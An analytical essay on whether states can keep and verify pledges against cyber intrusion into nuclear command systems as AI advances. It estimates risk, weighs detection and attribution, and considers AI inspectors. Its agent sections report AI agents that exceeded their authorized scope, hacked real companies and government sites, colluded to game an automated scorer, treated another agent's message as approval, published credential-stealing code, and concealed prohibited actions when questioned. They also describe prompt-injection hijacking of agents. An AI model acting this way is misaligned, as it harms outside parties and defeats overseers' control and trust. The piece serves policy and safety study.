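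B can search for an implant, but finding nothing doesn't prove that none exists. If B's search would find an implant half the time, a clean result lowers the 12% risk to about 6%. If it would find one 90% of the time, the risk falls to just over 1%. The pledge therefore reassures B much more when B also trusts its own technicians to find an implant.

The CSIS commentary argues that states should publicly renounce cyberattacks on nuclear systems even if nobody can verify the promise, because making it could set a norm and reduce fear. The example partly supports this, because a 12% risk is better than a 30% risk. But B might still consider 12% intolerable for the network that controls its nuclear weapons.

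### What might a frightened government do?

The wargame suggests that B would probably not launch a nuclear attack out of fear. It might become more cautious, as most of the vulnerable teams did. It might also spend more on repairs and backup channels, which would be good. Schneider and colleagues recommend building networks with more connections and fewer central hubs, partly because attackers would then be less confident of success.

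B could also raise its alert level or let local commanders launch without orders from the capital. Schneider warns that fear of hacking could lead to both, and that even a minor cyber operation might then contribute to an accidental launch. A would see B's forces becoming more ready and might not know why, which would give it a stronger reason to break the pledge and look inside B's NC3.

However, the players in the game had stronger grounds for fear than news reports would give B. Their intelligence services had told them that the neighbour held a specific exploit, whereas B would know only that the tools for finding such exploits had improved. That might lead B to request a larger budget rather than change launch authority, unless a crisis was already under way.

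News about AI could also make A overconfident. A's leaders may read that a model broke into a hardened test network and assume that their own untested access to B's relay will work. This may be the more serious danger, because the teams with an exploit took more risks in the game than the teams with only a vulnerability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a collection of articles, warns that hype about new technology also shapes decisions before a crisis, while governments are testing and fielding weapons.

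The evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears only indirectly on how leaders behave when they hold or fear secret access. The laboratory results give governments a reason to revise their estimates of what a rival can do, but they don't show whether any government has done so. Schneider's 2026 article is mainly a theory of how a network's structure affects the risk, but it also raises a problem specific to AI. Military staff may not understand the algorithms that sort their warning data, so a small manipulation could make them distrust everything the system shows them.

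War on the Rocks discusses a nuclear wargame in which AI models were the players. The game may help in deciding whether to let models advise commanders, but it is poor evidence of how a human leader would react to news about AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental games to study how AI influences people making hard decisions.

A useful experiment would repeat the 2018–2020 game with two changes. All teams would have the same network and no confirmed intruder, but only some would read that AI had made break-ins much easier. Half the teams in each group would also have a no-access pledge with the neighbour. The organizers could then measure how much the news frightened people and how much of that fear the pledge removed.

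## Could an autonomous agent break a pledge without authorization?

State A might sign a no-access pledge and order its operators to stay out of nuclear systems, but its intrusion agent might still enter State B's relay. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. She told a US-China expert dialogue that the target might then struggle to tell whether the intrusion was accidental or ordered, according to The Straits Times.

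There is no public record of an AI agent entering an NC3 network. In 2026, however, agents from several companies entered systems they were not authorized to access, mostly during training or testing. These incidents are good evidence that agents can act without authorization, but much weaker evidence of how often a military agent would.

An agent could get into NC3 without authorization in five ways. It might exceed its assigned scope to finish a task, mistake a nuclear system for a permitted one, or release code that spreads too far. An outsider might take control of it, or it might belong to a company and have no military orders.

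### Leaving scope to finish a task

Suppose A sends an agent into B's army supply network to find out where fuel is going. The agent can't open the fuel records, but it finds a password that works on another network and looks for the records there. That network includes the relay. A would break its pledge this way only if the permitted network connects to the nuclear one, the agent uses that connection despite its instructions, and no barrier or person stops it in time.

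The 2026 incidents offer plenty of evidence about agents that went beyond their limits, but none about connections to nuclear networks. The most serious began in July as a set of difficult hacking exercises at OpenAI. The company had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got onto it, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

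OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for six days, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts covering one week. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its own report.

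The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it because they had cheated, so they spent days attacking another company without improving their scores. A military agent that got stuck on a well-defended network might also turn to other networks.

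Some agents refused to take part, which is mildly encouraging. But keeping a pledge requires every agent to stay out, and B would not care how many had declined.

AISI had its own incident later that month, during a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

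AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with proper instructions. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

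AISI then looked for similar behaviour in a simulation, again with the classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's main caveat is that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

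Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. A military that requires its agents to ask permission would need to be very careful about what counts as approval.

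In AISI's simulation, Astra completed unauthorized attacks more than four times as often as Sol. But in OpenAI's own tests, Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra never did, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. A government that relied on either test alone could therefore pick the wrong model for its own operations.

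### Mistaking a nuclear system for a permitted one

An agent could also break the pledge while following its instructions exactly. Suppose state A authorizes it to enter state B's military communications but not anything nuclear, and it enters a relay that carries both conventional military traffic and nuclear launch orders. For this to happen, A's intelligence must have missed the relay's nuclear role, and the agent must fail to notice that role before it enters.

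Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, warned about this risk well before agents could carry out intrusions. They added that entangled systems often get less security scrutiny because their owners don't think of them as nuclear. An agent looking for the weakest way into a military network might therefore target these systems.

Human operators can make the same mistake, but an agent could make it more often because it can enter many machines before anyone has checked what those machines do.

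The best evidence about mistaken targets comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the internet available.

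In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so in four runs it attacked the real company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognized that the system was real but continued, in two cases after deciding that the real company must be part of the exercise.

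An unreleased Claude model did better in a different exercise. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realized the system was unrelated to its task. Anthropic thinks newer models may handle such situations more appropriately, though it acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish this. If A's agent stopped only after entering B's relay, that would limit the damage, but A would already have broken a no-access pledge.

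All of Anthropic's models ran without the usual filters against misuse. The company regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model pursuing its own goals, which seems fair. But that offers a government little reassurance, because a military agent would also depend on what its operators told it. If A's target list wrongly labels the relay as conventional, even a perfectly obedient agent will enter it.

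An agent might sometimes catch the error, because it can read thousands of configuration files and notice a reference to a missile unit that a tired analyst would miss. But A would have to tell the agent which signs to look for, and B has good reason to keep those signs secret. Some of them may be visible only from inside the relay.

### Code that spreads further than planned

Self-spreading code copies itself from machine to machine without waiting for an operator. It could break the pledge only if its limits failed or were too loose, and a copy got into B's NC3, perhaps on a technician's laptop.

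This problem predates AI agents. The Stuxnet worm reached an Iranian facility with no internet connection and also infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. It did little damage elsewhere because its developers had designed it to sabotage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Even a dormant copy of such a worm in B's relay would break a no-access pledge.

NotPetya had no such limits. The US and British governments blamed Russia's military for releasing it in Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world, crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and, presumably by accident, hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

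The nearest parallel from 2026 is a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published during one of Anthropic's exercises. The package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, though it did not copy itself. One of those systems belonged to a security company the model had no prior information about. The package stole credentials from the company, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and never reconsidered.

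AI could make self-spreading code safer by checking each new machine more carefully before acting. But Stuxnet's developers could test its fixed trigger in advance, while nobody can test every decision an improvising agent might make on an unfamiliar network. If copies of the agent can also leave messages for one another, a mistake by one may spread to the rest. In AISI's incident, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

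### Somebody else takes control of the agent

A third country might want to start a crisis between A and B, and could try to use A's agent to do it. The third country would have to get commands or misleading text to the agent, the agent would have to act on them, and it would need enough access to reach B's NC3. The evidence would then point to A, because A's agent had carried out the intrusion.

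Government testers have shown that an outsider can take over a commercial agent. In July 2025 CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session. CAISI was working with OpenAI to find and fix such flaws, so this success rate applies to the product before it was fixed.

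The Hugging Face incident involved a cruder kind of influence. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead and setting a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization. No outsider was involved, but a hostile intelligence service could presumably write a similar message.

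OpenAI says it is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. It also says, based on its own results, that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. A military agent would face a harder version of the problem, since B could have written almost everything the agent reads inside B's network. B's defenders might plant false instructions to lead an intruder away from valuable machines, and could push the agent towards the relay without meaning to.

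### A company's agent with no military orders

Companies run far more agents than militaries are publicly reported to run, and most are not meant to hack anything. To reach NC3, one of them would need a route from the internet, a reason to follow it, and a way past any protection along the way. Core nuclear systems are isolated, so such a route is unlikely. An agent could more plausibly reach a supplier's office network or a shared support system.

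AI companies' agents have already reached government systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent accessed patient records, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* calls the incident the first known case of AI hacking a government network.

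The US incidents were milder. An OpenAI agent used login credentials it found online to get Census Bureau data, although the data was public. Other agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shared it on another website. OpenAI confirmed both cases, denied that either was a breach, and said it was still investigating a third at the Department of Education, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

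Researchers at Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI behaviour, discovered the Education case. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 requests to the department's civil rights site on a single day, including a basic hacking attempt that failed. The agents were apparently trying to answer a research question about school counsellors and bullying. The researchers also found similar failed attempts at Canada's national archives, among requests for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but did not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI.

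An agent can try hacking even when its task doesn't involve it. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* explains that when ordinary methods failed, some agents tried other ways to get the information they were seeking, including looking for security flaws.

There is no public evidence that any of the probed sites had a nuclear role. Cable and colleagues list activity on websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the SEC, and agencies in five states. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* adds the Navy. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, runs the US nuclear forces, and the Navy operates the missile submarines, but both have many public websites unrelated to launching missiles. Cable and colleagues found no case in their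 data of agents obtaining non-public information, and they could not tie all the activity to OpenAI.

DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former US officials had warned in August that agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems. A similar unintentional intrusion at a missile supplier could reach one of the targets that NTI's pledge would put off limits. The wording of the pledge should settle whether a government is responsible for a company's agent.

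### The victim may find out first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. If A were in OpenAI's position, B could accuse A of entering the relay, and A could sincerely deny it, then discover after four days, a long delay in a nuclear crisis, that B was right.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams noticed an agent getting unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI was also slow to find its agents' activity on other websites. In September, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for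 unauthorized communication, but that this did not amount to hacking.

AISI was much quicker. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the misbehaviour started, and contained the incident within about an hour. Sometimes neither side notices an intrusion when it happens. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching old transcripts, and the two victims it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

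A can't rely on the agent to report what it did. In a separate set of AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take out-of-scope or prohibited actions in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models often failed to admit this when questioned afterwards.

### How often might it happen?

A rough estimate of accidental breaches needs three quantities:

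expected breaches per year = N × p × q

Here N is the number of operations A runs each year, p is the chance that an operation leaves its scope, and q is the chance that a stray operation enters B's NC3. The inputs below are illustrative, and no public source gives a value for q.

| Operations per year (N) | Chance of leaving scope (p) | Chance of landing in NC3 (q) | Expected breaches per year |
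|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.8 |

With the lowest inputs, A would accidentally break its pledge about once every thousand years, and both governments could reasonably ignore the problem. With the highest inputs, if operations are independent, A would have a 55% chance of at least one breach each year, and the pledge could hardly last.

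The value of 0.08 for p comes from AISI's incident, where agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's review gives a rate of six in 141,006, or about 0.00004, which is nearly 2,000 times lower. Much of this gap probably exists because AISI gave its agents open internet access and an unusually hard task, while Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of runs in environments that were mostly supposed to be sealed. A sealed environment can keep p low even if the agent would leave given the chance.

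The model matters too. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 strayed in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models didn't stray in any of their 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. Some agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

The 2026 record is almost useless for estimating q. None of the known stray agents landed in NC3, but even if we generously counted 30 separate incidents, zero landings would still be compatible with a true chance of almost 10%. The agents also weren't operating against military networks, and an agent already inside B's military communications is much closer to the relay than one looking up school statistics. On the other hand, stray agents go where they expect to find something useful, and an isolated nuclear network may be unreachable and contain nothing useful to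 them.

A could instead start from the accident rate it will tolerate, say one accidental breach per century, or 0.01 a year. With 10,000 operations and a p of 0.08, q must be no higher than about 1 in 80,000. A would need to know B's networks extremely well to be sure of that, and a no-access pledge rules out the most obvious way of learning about them.

The formula also leaves out some accidents. An agent that mistakes the relay for a conventional system never leaves its assigned scope, so this risk has to be added separately. One piece of self-spreading code could cause several breaches. N does not include company agents, which A's government may not know about.

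### Would a military be more careful?

These were tests in which companies and AISI had removed protections to see what their models could do, so they may be a poor guide to military operations. Anthropic's prompt also placed no limit on where Claude could look for its target. A military unit would probably give its agent a fixed list of targets, use narrower tools, and have officers and lawyers review the plan. Even the hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign, who had no pledge to keep, had people approve the important steps.

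Some evidence suggests that controls work. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of exercise. In some tests, the rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but nobody had switched it on for those exercises. A hundredfold reduction in p would cut the worst case in the table from 0.8 breaches a year to 0.008, or one every 125 years.

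OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have since tightened their procedures. OpenAI now requires monitoring of tests in which its more capable models use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, its staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring. A military could copy most of these measures.

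However, some protections don't suit an intrusion agent. The classifiers exist to block hacking, so a military would have to remove them. Anthropic's unreleased model stopped when it realized that its target was real, but a military agent's targets would always be real. Live monitoring is also harder, because an agent hidden in B's network can't constantly send its reasoning back to A without risking detection. If an officer has to approve each step, A loses much of the speed and scale that made the agent attractive. Help Net Security reported in December that the newest models had taken over a hardened test network when given only a goal, so they can also do more before anyone intervenes.

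Little public evidence exists on how any military reviews operations by AI agents, so nobody outside government can say how far the objection holds. A careful unit would probably keep its agents in scope far more often than AISI did in July, and a hundredfold improvement is believable. Review helps much less with entanglement, because if A's officers also think the relay is an ordinary communications post, they will approve the operation.

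## Does AI-assisted defense make restraint easier to monitor?

State B can't watch State A's hackers, so it checks A's no-access pledge mainly by searching its own network. B has to notice an intrusion, find all of it, tell spying from preparation for an attack, work out who did it, and persuade others without exposing its own secrets. AI already helps defenders notice and find intrusions, at least when the methods are familiar. It helps less with attribution, and may help a disguised intruder more than the defender there.

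### Noticing an intrusion

Networks record events such as logins, file changes and connections. Security software flags the suspicious ones, and an analyst decides which alerts to investigate. Companies often get tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025). It cites academic studies that put the share of false alarms near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%.

Suppose B screens 10 million events a day, and its software wrongly flags one in 100,000. B gets 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If A's operators set off one real alarm that year, a tired analyst could easily dismiss it with the rest. B needs a second test that removes nearly all the false alarms and keeps the real one.

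An AI model can act as this second test by reading each alert, searching the logs for related activity and deciding whether a person should review it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly but dismissed one of the five real attacks. On a different set of alerts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught every real attack and cleared 46 of 50 false alarms.

A larger test was less encouraging at first. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five standard ways of organizing a model's investigation on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. 225 of the alerts came from an attack. All five methods used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and they missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

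The models often searched the logs, found nothing, and treated that as evidence that there was no attack. Under one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. Having the model check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one version, the check corrected 25 decisions but turned 132 correct ones wrong.

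The researchers then split the work between several copies of the model. One investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was thorough. This system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly sent 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones (1.2%) to analysts. If B's second test worked as well, it would reduce 100 false alarms a day to about one, at roughly 11 cents per alert.

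But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scanning of websites, which is nothing like a patient intrusion into a missile relay. The system missed four of the other five. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. That is better evidence, but the sample is very small.

The second test also covers only what the first one flags. An intruder who behaves like an ordinary user may never set off an alert, and AI could make this easier by learning and copying the habits of B's administrators. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs that pitted AI attackers against AI defenders, ten on a simulated company network and ten on a simulated military one. In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers took over the defender's monitoring tool and sent their commands through it.

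The defenders never noticed the attacker in three of the 20 runs. In the other 17, they took from eight minutes to more than two hours to notice it. These attackers made little effort to hide, so a careful intelligence service would probably be harder to detect. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company that built one of the two defending models.

A nuclear relay may be easier to watch than an office, because few people use it and its traffic is presumably regular. But old equipment may keep few logs, and an isolated network can't send them to a model on a company's servers. B would need a model small enough to run inside the network. In a test on 300 alerts, Tsegai and colleagues' system did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as with GPT-4.1. Four other open models did worse, including two much larger than Qwen.

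### Finding the rest of it

If B removes one implant and leaves another, A still has access. B's technicians therefore have to examine any suspicious files. They often have to work out what a program does from its machine instructions alone, which is slow and requires expertise.

Microsoft's AI system Project Ire takes a file of unknown origin, reconstructs how it works, and classifies it as malicious or harmless, with supporting evidence. Microsoft announced early results in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system caught 83% of the malicious files in a public set of Windows drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. On nearly 4,000 harder files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, it caught only 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones.

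The harder test matters more to B, because A would presumably choose an implant that existing tools don't recognize. Newer models may do better, but in August 2026 Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still reported only the driver results and said the tool "will ship" in the company's security products.

Microsoft also reports that 89% of the hard files the system flagged were malicious. That figure depends on how common malicious files were in the test, and Microsoft's other numbers imply that they made up more than half of it. If only one file in every 1,000 at B's relay were malicious, the same system would wrongly flag about 40 harmless files per 1,000 and have a 26% chance of flagging the malicious one, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

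AI may also make implants harder to find. Once defenders find one, they rely on searching other machines for the same code. If A has a model write a different implant for each machine, finding one will help B much less in finding the others.

Eventually B finishes its search and finds nothing more. The better the search, the more reassuring this is. Suppose B initially thought there was a 20% chance of an implant, and its search had a 70% chance of finding one if it existed. The chance that an implant exists and the search missed it is 20% × 30%, or 6%. The chance that there was never an implant is 80%. After a clean search, the chance of an implant is therefore 6 in 86, or about 7%.

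| Chance that the search would find an implant | Chance that one is there after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 83% (Project Ire's rate on Windows drivers) | 4% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 26% (Project Ire's rate on hard files) | 16% |

Project Ire's rates are for single files given to it, so they are only a rough guide to how it would perform when searching a whole network. The table also assumes that B correctly dismisses any false alarms.

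Searching again helps only if the second search could find what the first one missed. If two searches each have an independent 70% chance of finding an implant, two clean results lower the risk that one is present to about 2%. If B runs the same tool twice and it misses the same things, the risk stays at 7%, where it was after the first search.

### Why B can't know its own detection rate

B can measure part of its detection rate by hiding harmless test implants in its network and counting how many its technicians find. But this only measures detection of methods that B's testers think of. If A uses a method nobody in B has seen and the technicians miss it, B won't know that it missed anything.

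A sabotage program called fast16 went without a public explanation for about two decades. The security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026 and dated it to 2005, according to The Hacker News (2026). A defender who calculated a detection rate in 2010 could not have counted fast16 among the misses. Researchers had found the file years earlier but analyzed it only recently, OODA Loop reports. AI could help by examining old files that no expert has had time to read.

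AI could also help B test how well it detects implants. B could have one model generate thousands of new implants and see how many another model finds, which would be a harder test than a collection of old samples. But similar models may overlook the same techniques, and A may have a better model. B would probably end up with a range for its detection rate rather than a single figure. If that range were 40% to 95%, the chance that an implant remains after a search finds nothing could be anywhere from 13% to 1%.

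### Was it spying or preparation for sabotage?

Under a pledge that bans only attacks, B has to work out what an implant is for. Sometimes the code makes this clear because it does things that spying wouldn't require. Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the program contained 101 rules for altering two commercial simulation programs. The rules took effect at densities that pointed to simulations of a nuclear detonation, and in some cases cut results to 10% of their true value.

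The rules also fell into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software. This suggests that the attackers kept up with their target's upgrades, so the code held some evidence of how long the operation lasted. AI can speed up this kind of analysis. But fast16 targeted weapons design, and analysts could read its purpose because the attackers had to write the sabotage into the program in advance.

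The implant in B's relay waits for a later command, so even a perfect analysis would show only that it can receive one. An implant that takes instructions from an AI agent would be even harder to interpret, because its code might contain only a general ability to run commands, and its purpose would depend on orders A had not yet sent. A no-access pledge avoids this problem because any implant would violate it, whatever its purpose.

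### Who did it?

To identify an intruder, investigators compare its code, servers and methods with those of known groups. In *AURA* (2025), the best of four AI models picked the right group from more than 150 candidates 63% of the time, and its top two guesses included the right group 73% of the time. The models were considerably more accurate at naming the country, which is more useful for a pledge between governments.

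*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) is a case study of a January 2022 cyberattack by Russian military intelligence on Ukrainian government bodies. The evidence overlapped with the methods of two Russian units, and ChatGPT pointed to the right one most clearly when the researchers gave it extra intelligence. Confusing the two units wouldn't matter for monitoring a pledge, since both belong to the same government. The researchers also ran the test after investigators had established who was responsible, so it is weak evidence that AI could attribute a new attack.

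An intruder may also try to frame another country (a "false flag"). *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists detecting false flags as a separate task for AI analysts, such as spotting text planted in a program to mimic another group's tools.

AI makes this kind of imitation easier. Balassone and colleagues told their attacking agents to imitate five well-known hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) using public descriptions of how each group works. In the ten company runs, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers conclude that this kind of evidence can no longer support attribution.

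I think there are good grounds for saying that this goes too far. Many groups use the same common techniques, so a fairly high match may not be hard to achieve. The agents also didn't reproduce the custom malware or the efforts to hide that make some of these groups distinctive. The test measured overlap with a public catalogue, not whether the agents could fool an experienced analyst. Governments can also draw on intercepted messages and human sources, which an imitator can't copy from a public profile.

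Still, evidence from methods alone should now count for less. Suppose B thinks A and a third country are equally likely to have planted the implant, and that A's operators would leave traces typical of A 90% of the time. If a third country would leave such traces only 5% of the time, finding them makes B about 95% sure that A was responsible. If easier imitation raises the 5% to 60%, the same traces make B only 60% sure.

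Two countries that use the same AI model might also leave similar traces without trying to. All five imitated groups began their attacks with the same techniques. But few governments could get into an isolated nuclear missile relay, so B would start with a short list of suspects, though A would probably be on it.

### Convincing everyone else

Suppose B is sure that A planted the implant and wants to convince its allies. The most convincing evidence would be the implant, the logs, and an account of where B's technicians found it. Publishing this evidence would reveal which device the relay uses, what it connects to, and how B detects intruders. If B keeps the evidence secret, outsiders may doubt the accusation, as some did when Anthropic blamed China for the GTG-1002 campaign without releasing technical traces.

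AI could help B remove sensitive details from the logs or build a replica of the relay for demonstrating the implant. But it could also help a government forge logs and implants, so outsiders would have less reason to trust an edited version. B could publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence, as Anthropic did with its unreleased vulnerability reports, but this wouldn't prove that the evidence was genuine.

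B could also complain to A in private. If A planted the implant, A already knows about the relay and learns little from the complaint. If a third country planted it, B may have told A where one of B's nuclear relays is.

### What is public about AI on nuclear networks?

None of these tests took place on a nuclear network. The most direct public statement about AI in NC3 cybersecurity comes from an interview with the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks (2026). They said that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon, but that work such as "incorporating AI in nuclear NC3 cybersecurity" had continued. There are no public figures for how well it works. According to Su and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2025 only that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way.

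Su and colleagues also warn that corrupted training data could distort the output of AI systems that support nuclear decisions. Security monitoring has a similar weakness. If A's implant is already in the relay when B trains a model to recognize normal activity, the model may classify the implant's activity as normal. Su and colleagues recommend that governments include AI failures in their fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems.

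### Could an AI inspector check A without learning its secrets?

So far B has looked only at its own network. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest placing an AI inspector inside the rival's facilities, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". The inspector would analyze code and commands on site and could in principle reveal only whether the facility was complying with an agreement, whereas a human inspector might pass on secrets.

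The proposal is for checking whether a rival's AI project is building a dangerous new model. To check a no-access pledge, the inspector would have to read the orders and logs of A's hacking units and report whether anyone had entered B's NC3. This would be harder in several ways.

A hacking team needs only a few computers and can work almost anywhere, unlike a large AI project, which needs big data centres. A state could let inspectors into its official headquarters and run the forbidden operation from another building. If the inspectors found no violation, their finding would cover only the places the state chose to show them.

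The inspector would also have to know which networks belong to B's NC3, so B would be putting its most sensitive list into a machine inside A's headquarters. Even if A couldn't open the machine, it might learn the list by feeding the inspector fake records of intrusions into different networks and seeing which ones produced a verdict of "violation". Limiting the number of inspections would reduce this risk, but it would give B fewer chances to catch A.

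Both governments would have to trust the inspector as well. A would worry that B had hidden a way to send secrets home in the model, and B would worry that A had tampered with the model or misled it, since A controls everything it reads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspections relied on physical measurements that experts could check independently. Under a 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent test for AI systems, and they think current methods of examining a model's inner workings are too immature to give conclusive evidence.

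A more modest version might work sooner. The two states could jointly build a sealed computer on which an AI model examines a single disputed implant and reports whether the implant could alter messages. This wouldn't require B to reveal its network or A to open its headquarters. The result could help settle what the implant was capable of, though B could still have forged it or A could deny planting it.

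### Could better defences replace the pledge?

If A can't get into B's NC3, B has less need for A's promise to stay out. AI could help B keep A out by finding flaws before A does, tightening security settings and separating parts of the network.

The simulated military network in Balassone and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this. Barriers divided it into separate sections, and the attackers did not take it in any of the ten runs, although in one they gained control of two machines after the defender's session had ended. Balassone and colleagues credit the network's layout, because the result was the same with both defending models. But they compared only two networks, and the company network also had preset passwords that made it easier to attack.

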